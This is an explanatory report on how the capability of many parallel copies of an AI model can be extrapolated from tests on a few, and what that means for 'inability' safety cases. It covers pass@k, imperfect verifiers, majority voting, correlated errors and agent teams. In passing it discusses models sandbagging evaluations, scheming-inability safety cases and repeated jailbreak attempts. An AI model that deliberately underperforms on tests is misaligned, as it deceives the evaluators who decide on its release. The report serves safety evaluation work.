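# Extrapolating AI capability as the number of parallel model instances grows

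## What is being extrapolated, and why does it matter for safety claims?

Extrapolating AI capability across population sizes means estimating what many copies of a model could do from tests on a few. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model, with its own context (the text available to it) and its own stream of actions. The population size, N, is the number of copies of one model working on the same task. A model is software, so raising N takes only hardware and money. Extrapolation matters most for dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon, because a developer may justify releasing a model by citing its failure at such tasks in testing.

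Those tests usually run one copy or a few dozen, but real populations can be far larger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents (copies with tools that let them act) worked on it, at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The solution took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Large populations also turn up in security incidents, including the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

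By comparison, the largest fixed teams in any reported test had a hundred agents, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents with collective rewards. The extrapolation ratio is the population size in a claim divided by the largest size tested. For a claim about 10,000 copies, it is 100 if the tests went up to a hundred copies and 10,000 if they used only one. The Navier–Stokes effort provides little of the missing evidence. It shows that populations of this size are practical, but nobody knows how much the size contributed because, as *Avalon-M1* notes, OpenAI attempted no single-agent run, and its researchers moved agents between problems and carried insights from group to group.

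### The inability argument

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with every safeguard removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard steps of this argument.

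1. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks should be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (extra training) on them.
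4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, although it may learn and people may modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to keep up with real attackers and with the model.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to cyberattacks. Each of its threat models combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them, with score thresholds that correspond to different levels of attacker skill. The model is considered safe if it cannot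 raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues write that elicitation can fall short because the evaluators don't try hard enough or because the model underperforms on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. To address the first problem, they recommend using fine-tuning, tools and a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and memory and, in a team, channels to other copies), and improving the setup repeatedly until the gains become small.

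### Where the number of copies enters

None of the six steps mentions a number of copies, but Clymer and colleagues want the conclusion to hold even if somebody put the model on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers sample wording that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Anyone with those resources can run a great many copies, so the claim covers any number of copies even though the evidence may come from testing only one.

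The argument here depends on the proxy tasks. One copy's failure at a proxy task shows that a strategy is out of reach only if a thousand copies couldn't carry it out either, and that separate assumption needs its own defense. The number of copies also affects elicitation. If running many copies gets better results from a model, then testing one copy under-elicits the model in much the same way as testing it without tools. Goemans and colleagues do not treat the number of copies as part of elicitation, and they leave the ways AI might enable larger or more frequent attacks to later research.

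Clymer and colleagues bring in numbers at a later stage, when the developer adds up the risk from all its deployed systems. If each of n systems independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. They call this model naive because a developer that sees a failed attempt will react to it. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of being caught, and the developer shuts everything down at the first catch. On their formula for independent attempts, the chance that a success comes before a catch is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, and adding copies cannot raise it above that. Without monitoring, at least one of 10,000 attempts with the same chance of success would almost certainly succeed.

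Watching for failed attempts does give real reassurance, but an inability argument can't rely on it, because it is a safeguard and the argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. If anyone can download the model's weights, or if an attacker practises on a private copy of the target, the naive formula is closer to the truth than the one that assumes failed attempts are noticed.

Clymer and colleagues describe a "hivemind" threat, in which a large collection of cooperating systems might share insights to develop a biological weapon that no member could develop alone. They suggest measuring how the quality of the research changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They also admit that standard evaluations may become impractical with thousands of systems, and that the systems might sandbag as more of them coordinate.

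Published safety cases have left even more basic questions open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" in the argument was the language model alone or also its harness, memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or a company of about 185,000 people. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. Without a clear definition of the system and where it runs, readers also cannot tell how many copies the safety case covers.

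A follow-up analysis, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), includes an open objection, rated as highly important, that a harness, tools, memory and accumulated context might add abilities the evaluated model lacked. Other copies of the model could plausibly do the same. According to the analysis, there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch and relying on safeguards. That would make the problem less pressing but would not remove it, because safeguards also have to withstand many copies.

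Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require every safety case to specify its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The scope is an obvious place to state the number of model copies. Their illustrative example gives the model to anyone with a free online account and allows a buffer for a year of improvements in harnesses and prompting, but it doesn't specify the number of copies.

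### Three ways to use N copies

Even a stated N settles little until one knows what happens to the copies' work.

Independent copies attempt the same task without seeing one another's work. Sometimes one success is enough, and a verifier (a test, program or judge that determines whether an attempt succeeded) can identify it. This is often true of software exploits, because a single working exploit gives the attacker access, which also confirms that it works. A thousand failed attempts cost the attacker only money, unless they alert the defender.

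Without a verifier, the attacker with independent copies must vote on their answers or choose among them. Suppose 1,000 copies each propose a laboratory procedure and three of the proposals would work. A majority vote will very likely select a popular but wrong one, and trying every proposal may be too slow or too dangerous. More copies make it more likely that a good answer exists, but whether they also make the attacker more likely to act on it depends on the method of choosing.

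A team is a set of copies that share messages, files or findings while they work on one task. In the experiments in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own workspace and context but can read and post on a common forum. Nobody assigns the work, and the team's result is the best verified submission from any member. Because the copies communicate, the chance that one succeeds alone no longer determines the chance that the team succeeds. A team may solve a task that no member could solve alone, or its members may all adopt the same mistake from one another.

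An attacker can also mix these uses. Wang and colleagues ran several small teams side by side and kept the best team's result. On one task, writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 points out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. Both setups use 100 copies of the same model, so a safety claim that gives N but not the arrangement is still ambiguous.

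### Per-attempt success and pass@k

For independent copies with a verifier the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one copy succeeds at a given task in one attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaged over a set of tasks, this is pass@k: the share of tasks on which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

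Testers do not know p. They have n attempts at a task, of which s succeeded. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard direct estimator for one task:

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimator takes every possible group of k attempts out of the n and counts the share of groups that contain a success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two succeed. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these consist of failures only. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into the earlier formula gives 67%, and that shortcut runs too low on average.

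A similar count works for tasks graded by score rather than pass or fail. Wang and colleagues give the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best score is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

Both calculations work only for k up to n, the number of runs collected, because one cannot draw a group of 1,000 attempts from a pool of 100. Beyond n, any estimate of pass@k relies on a model of how success behaves rather than a direct count.

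This limit matters most when s = 0, which is the case an inability argument relies on. The estimator then returns zero for every k at which it can be computed, whatever the true p. If p is 0.1%, a hundred attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and the tester will report a pass@100 of zero, even though ten thousand attempts would produce at least one success with a probability above 99.99%.

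Kazdan and colleagues also state that the formula assumes every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success. Pass@k therefore does not cover methods that use the results of earlier attempts, such as repairing code after seeing its errors or adjusting an attack after a refusal. It also does not cover copies that work as a team. A developer who cites pass@k for a determined attacker is assuming that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

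### More copies, longer runs and the size of the budget

Adding copies differs from giving one copy more time or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A longer run lets a copy build on its own work but can leave it stuck on a bad idea, whereas a new copy starts afresh. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task of classifying the nodes of a network, using a model with 27 billion parameters. One agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, so the second 6 hours added only 0.7 points. Two agents working as a team for 6 hours, which also totals 12 agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points. This result comes from one task and one fairly small model, and other models may make better use of a long run.

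Run length can also change which of two models looks stronger. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that on two exploit-writing benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 starts out strong against the company's Mythos 5 with a 2-hour budget but falls behind at 6 hours. Developers base safety assessments partly on comparisons between models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Such a comparison may come out differently at another run length or population size.

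Experiments on the number of copies also differ in whether the total budget stays fixed or grows with each copy, and it is easy to mistake one kind for the other. *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cooperate in simulated physical environments, tested one to five agents under a fixed total budget of steps. Performance rose, levelled off and then fell. Each new agent leaves fewer steps for the rest, so the result shows how best to divide a given amount of computing. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, every agent gets 12 hours, so 100 agents get ten times as many hours in total as ten agents do.

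Safety claims about large N usually concern a total budget that grows with N, because the worry is an attacker who spends more. A downturn in performance under a fixed budget doesn't show that this attacker would do worse. A downturn under a growing budget is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Wang and colleagues found that a single large team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where they tried it, but someone with 100 copies can switch off 36 of them or split them into small teams. The best result an attacker can get therefore cannot fall as N rises, although the result of a particular arrangement can. A developer who cites that fall as evidence of safety is assuming the attacker won't find a better arrangement.

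## How does success change when the copies work alone?

On a single task with a perfect verifier, which accepts every success and rejects every failure, the group succeeds whenever at least one copy does. If the N copies' attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and adding copies can only raise it.

While N is well below 1/p, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to N. It reaches 63% at about N = 1/p and 95% at about N = 3/p.

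In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that assigns a nonzero probability to every possible sequence of tokens would, in theory, solve every problem given unlimited attempts. In practice, a p of 10^−30 is effectively zero, because nobody can run the roughly 10^30 copies needed. A claim about 10,000 copies depends on whether p is well below 1 in 10,000.

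### Task sets with the same average

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how the success rate varies from task to task, which matters here. The table gives the success rates of N copies on three hypothetical task sets, each with an average single-attempt success rate of 1%.

| Copies (N) | p = 0.01 on every task | p = 0.02 on half, zero on the rest | p = 0.0199 on half, 0.0001 on the rest |
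|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 43.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50.0% | 81.6% |

With ten copies, the three sets have similar success rates. With 500, the rate is about 99% if every task has p = 0.01, but about 50% if half the tasks are impossible. If those tasks are instead very hard, at p = 0.0001, the rate with 500 copies changes little, but 10,000 copies solve about 82% of the set instead of 50%.

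So the tasks with p near zero determine the curve at large N. Kazdan and colleagues note that distinguishing a task with p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 provides almost no information about that part of the curve, because any sizeable group of copies solves both.

Among sets of tasks with the same average p, the set whose tasks all have the same p has the highest success rate at every N. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on a set's success rate, though sometimes one far above the true rate (99% where the true rate is 50%).

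Some tasks in real benchmarks behave like the zeros in the table. Brown and colleagues ran eight models from the small, open Pythia family on competitive-programming problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. On a set of school maths problems, a much stronger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, solved all but one within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key was wrong for that one. A curve can therefore be flat because of errors in the benchmark as well as limits of the model.

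### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once rose steadily as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude, except for Pythia's failure at programming. Between one attempt and 10,000, the share rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B on competitive programming, and from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M on harder maths problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time reached 43%.

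These models are now old and weak, but the shape of their curves started a line of research. In most cases, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When success is close to 100%, it nearly equals the failure rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the failure rate by about the same factor. The power law fit some results only loosely, most visibly those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal maths proofs.

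A power law is surprising here because the failure rate on a single task is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Each doubling of N squares the failure rate, so 10% becomes 1% and then 0.01%. A power law falls much more slowly, and it comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty.

1. Let F(x) be the share of tasks with p below x, and suppose that F(x) ≈ C·x^a for small x, where C and a are positive constants. A small a means that many tasks crowd close to zero.
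2. On a task with small p, all N copies fail with probability (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).
3. This probability is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and close to 0 when p is far above it. N copies therefore solve nearly all the tasks above the line p = 1/N and almost none of those far below it.
4. The average failure rate is then roughly the share of tasks below the line, F(1/N) = C·N^(−a).
5. For the exact constant, average e^(−Np) over the tasks. Their density near zero is a·C·p^(a−1), and the integral of a·C·p^(a−1)·e^(−Np) over p comes to C·Γ(a + 1)·N^(−a). Γ is the gamma function, and for a between 0 and 1 the factor Γ(a + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1, so the rough argument was nearly right.

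If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then a = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(N + 1), so nine copies fail on 10% of the tasks and 99 copies fail on 1%. With a = 0.3, a tenfold increase in copies only halves the failure rate, so cutting it from 40% to 10% takes a hundred times as many copies.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proposed this explanation and checked it against the Pythia models' attempts at 128 maths problems and data from Hughes and colleagues (2024) on repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) for 159 harmful requests. Failure fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the averages followed power laws. The single-attempt success rates crowded near zero in the way the derivation requires. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average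 can follow a power law only if the success rates crowd near zero in this way.

The one exception in the jailbreak data supports the explanation. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, success rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in average success.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks have this structure because designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their tasks, and because researchers pay more attention to regular patterns like power laws. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. A single dangerous task has no exponent, only its own success probability p, and the probability of failing it falls exponentially once N passes 1/p. A power law can describe an attacker with many possible targets, but the exponent must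 then be estimated from those targets, not from a benchmark. Estimating the exponent from limited data is also difficult, because tasks with very small p show no successes.

Brown and colleagues also found that, within a family of models, the curves had the same slope on a logarithmic scale and differed mainly in their starting point. Going from one success rate to a higher one took about the same multiple of attempts for each model. A weaker model in such a family therefore needs a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's copies to match its success rate. Several attempts by a weaker model can still cost less than one by a stronger model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while one attempt per bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

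Tasks graded by score follow a simpler law. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that the best of n independent attempts gains 400 points of Elo (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) for every tenfold increase in n.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the verifier has been perfect. Proof checkers come close, but most other verifiers make two kinds of error. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits one of the accepted attempts at random and fails if there are none. The verifier accepts any one attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the attempt is both acceptable and correct with probability tp. Success on one task is therefore

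(tp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and tp/s is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. Adding copies moves the bracketed term towards 1 but doesn't change tp/s, so the success rate levels off at tp/s.

Suppose p = 0.1%, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. With ten copies, success is 0.95%, compared with 1.0% for a perfect verifier. With 1,000 copies it is 9.1%, compared with 63%, and adding more copies will not raise it. The same verifier does little harm on an easier task with p = 10%, where success can still reach about 92%. The paper shows that the loss from false acceptances is never more than N times the average f, so a flawed verifier can look perfect in small experiments.

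Rejecting correct attempts is a milder fault. It reduces p to tp, and the attacker can make up for that with more copies unless the verifier rejects every correct solution. The error is common. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming problems through the problems' test programs, and for 35 of the problems, some correct solutions failed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances in programming. They had models generate many solutions, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests and failed the hidden ones. Several were so prone to this that they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

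They also penalized mistakes. A correct solution earned one point, a false acceptance lost several, and finding nothing scored zero. When a false acceptance lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. Further attempts lowered the score, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, so the decline comes from the mix of tasks. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and solutions accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong than right.

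*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in collecting training data for maths. If the first accepted solution appears at attempt N, the estimated acceptance rate is 1/N, and the chance that the solution is wrong is roughly N times f, as long as that product is small. With f = 0.1%, a solution accepted at the tenth attempt is wrong about 1% of the time, and one accepted at the hundredth about 10%. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions found more false ones among the problems that had needed more attempts, and AI judges underestimated how many there were.

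When the verifier is another AI model, its false acceptances are concentrated among the most common errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Repeating the check may not help much, because repeated verifier calls on the same attempt are not independent (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*).

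The ceiling applies to an attacker who can submit only one answer. An attacker who can try many accepted candidates in the real world can exceed it. In the example with p = 0.1%, each accepted attempt is correct 9.1% of the time, so 30 of them contain at least one success about 94% of the time, and about 2,700 copies are enough to produce 30. Without the verifier, the attacker would need roughly 3,000 real trials for the same chance. The verifier therefore cuts the number of real trials by a factor of a hundred, even though it is far too weak to reliably identify a correct answer. This reduction helps the attacker a great deal if each trial takes a month of laboratory work, but little if a trial takes almost no effort.

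### Voting without a verifier

Without a verifier, the simplest method is to let the copies vote and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. Brown and colleagues compared voting with what a perfect verifier could achieve on maths problems. As the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) or a mixture of the two rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

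Voting levels off because a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common. With enough copies, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so the task ends up either always right or always wrong. At p = 30%, the correct answer may win if the wrong answers are scattered, but if 40% of the copies agree on one wrong answer, a large vote almost always fails.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the vote grows. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in GPT-3.5's accuracy on 500 factual claims, with between 2 and 1,000 calls for each. On one easy claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On one hard claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to be wrong.

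How quickly extra copies change accuracy on a question depends on how close the vote is. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a copy is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One copy scores 62.5% on average. Three copies score 64.6%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. Beyond that, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. The average drops to about 51% with 101 copies and eventually to 50%. Other mixtures of questions produce a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise. Chen and colleagues could predict the best number of calls from a small number of samples, though their work covers questions with few possible answers.

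Later work suggests the problem persists. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small language models, a vote of 64 samples does worse than a single sample on most hard science questions. The paper also tests two methods that need little compute for spotting these questions in advance, one based on how far a few samples agree and the other on how uncertain the model is about each token, but neither works.

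The reasoning modes of recent models may make voting less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept the models' weights fixed and switched only the reasoning mode on or off, over five benchmarks and about 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Weighting votes by confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after correction for the number of comparisons.

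*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that replace the most common answer after more reasoning or checking. This can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, and overall accuracy shows only the net effect. Correction may be impossible because the samples may not include the right answer. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one can raise accuracy, but the comparisons don't show that this beats using the stronger model alone.

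### Shared errors and the effective number of copies

Averaging works well when errors cancel, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. The effective number of copies puts a figure on the loss. Suppose N copies each make an estimate, every estimate has an error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The error of the average then has variance v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. With M fully independent copies it would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives

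M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

When r = 0, every copy counts in full, and when r = 1, all the copies together count as one. For values in between, M approaches 1/r as N grows. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, any number of copies counts as at most ten independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answers they believe in and the price serves as the group's estimate. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.696, so by the formula ten copies are equivalent to 1.38 independent ones. Adding copies did not improve the market's estimates.

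| Copies | Market accuracy | Effective number, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The figure of 0.696 may not apply in other settings. The traders could see the current price, so they were not fully independent. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, which may push the correlation up. But when Begin and colleagues ran single copies separately, without a market, the average correlation between copies of the same model was still 0.68 across four model families. Between copies of different models, it was 0.40.

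Preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rate highly, appears to cause part of the correlation. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. A higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, lowers the correlation. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced it from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy fell to 62%.

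Copies of a model can share errors even if they never communicate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this for Fermi estimation, which means making rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual copy's deviation from that average. The deviations of different copies were practically uncorrelated, but the model's average error on each question made up about 91% of the variance, and averaging cannot remove an error that every copy shares. Pooling thirty copies cut the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, the cut would have been 74% to 79%.

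Agreement among the copies can therefore be misleading. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) gave AI agents documents from which to estimate an unknown quantity, then combined their reports as if each were independent evidence. When all the reports came from a single source, the stated uncertainty range contained the true value 94% of the time with 1 report, but only 26% of the time with 32. Adding reports narrowed the range without making the combined estimate much more accurate. Spreading the reports over more independent sources removed the problem.

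Mixing different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Votes among the best models may therefore become less diverse as the models improve.

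### When one success is enough

An attacker with a good verifier needs only one copy to be right, whereas a vote needs most of the copies, or at least the largest group of them, to be right. Shared errors still matter to the attacker, but the effective number of copies is the wrong measure of how much they reduce the chance of success.

To see why, suppose that copies are independent on any given task, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found. For tasks that are either passed or failed, the correlation between two copies across a task set is then

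r = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)],

where m is the average of p over the tasks and Var(p) is its variance. So r measures how much the difficulty of the tasks varies. It does not show how many of the hard tasks are impossible and how many are merely very hard.

Suppose p = 0.73 on 13.7% of the tasks in one set and zero on the rest, and a second set is the same except that the zeros are 0.001. In both sets the average p is about 0.1, the correlation is about 0.7, and no number of copies is worth more than about 1.4 independent ones. Yet 10,000 copies with a perfect verifier solve 13.7% of the tasks in the first set and practically all of them in the second. A developer therefore can't cite a low effective number to show that 10,000 copies are little better than one at finding a single working exploit, because that number applies to averaging and voting rather than to search.

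Copies can also share a weakness that has nothing to do with the task, such as an unhelpful prompt. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, some runs of the same model used a different version of the instructions, and copies in the same run then shared an extra error. Two such copies' deviations from the question's average had a correlation of up to 0.65. Similarly, in a safety test where every copy gets the same prompt and harness, p may be near zero for that setup but considerably higher for another, and running more copies with the first setup will not reveal the difference.

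An attacker can vary the setup from copy to copy. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. This kind of variety has modest value for a vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič pooled estimates from different models, none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than pooling estimates from the best single model, because the weaker models pulled the average towards their own errors. In a search with a reliable verifier, a weaker model's wrong answers waste only computing time, and any task that it alone can solve adds to the number solved.

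## How does success change when the copies work as a team?

No general formula gives the chance of success for copies that can read one another's work, so testers have to run teams of different sizes and compare the results. Few groups have done so, and their results vary. In some experiments the success rate rises up to the largest team tried, in some it peaks and then drops, and in others it falls as soon as a second agent joins. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tasks, in how the agents share work, and in whether a larger team gets a larger budget.

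### Small teams, large teams and separate agents

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on 12 tasks that range from speeding up code for graphics chips to exploiting a browser. Every agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, for 12 hours (6 on the browser task), so the total budget grew with the number of agents. For each task, the researchers collected about 100 solo runs and about ten runs of a ten-agent team. The table shows results for seven of the tasks. Each task is scored on its own scale, and higher is better on all of them.

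| Task | One agent, average | Best of 100 separate agents | One team of ten, average | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal maths proof | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 109.0 |
| Classifying network nodes | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Chip code, attention layer | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Chip code, text generation | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
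| Ad placement | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Browser exploit | 3.75 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 7.00 |

The best score from separate agents leveled off early, with 50 agents achieving between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. Teams of ten kept improving for longer. On average, they outscored the same number of separate agents by 10% with ten agents and by 27% with 100. With 100 agents, the teams were ahead on 10 of the 12 tasks. One of the two exceptions was the text-generation code, where almost every attempt scored zero and the agents had little to share.

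On the attention-layer task, going from ten separate agents to a hundred raised the expected best score only from 11.2 to 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best solo agent. A tester who ran only separate agents, even a hundred of them, would have underestimated the model's limit.

A team may beat a lone agent because it gets more attempts rather than because of sharing. One team of ten beat the expected best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. But sharing added nothing for teams of two on the network task, where after 6 hours the teams averaged 57.4 and the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6. Those teams beat one agent by 5.4 points, mostly because of the second attempt.

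On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 separate agents. Ten was not always the best team size, though, since both teams of 50 on the network task reached the maximum score of 100.

The evidence for the decline is thin. Most results for teams of 64 and 100 come from two runs each, and the team of 100 on the attention-layer task has only one graded run. There are so few runs because a team of 100 needs 100 test chips, plus 40 more chips to run the model, for 12 hours. The forum index also differed by team size. Teams of up to ten saw the whole index, while teams of 64 and 100 saw only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones. This difference can't by itself explain the drop from 64 to 100, since both sizes used the shortened index,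 but it makes the comparison with small teams harder to interpret.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to copying. In one nine-agent run on the groundwater task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a peer's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying is useful while the shared idea is good, but it leaves fewer agents looking for a better one. This explanation is plausible, but the published counts of copying cover only teams of 2 to 32 agents, so nobody has shown that it gets worse between 64 and 100.

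Teams had a smaller advantage with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten stayed clearly ahead on two of the eight tasks and tied on three. On the browser exploit, where teamwork had helped the weaker model, separate agents were ahead until both groups reached the top score of 16.

### Why ten small teams can beat one large team

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a short statistical model. Suppose the scores of single runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the expected best of N independent runs is roughly

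μ + σ√(2 ln N).

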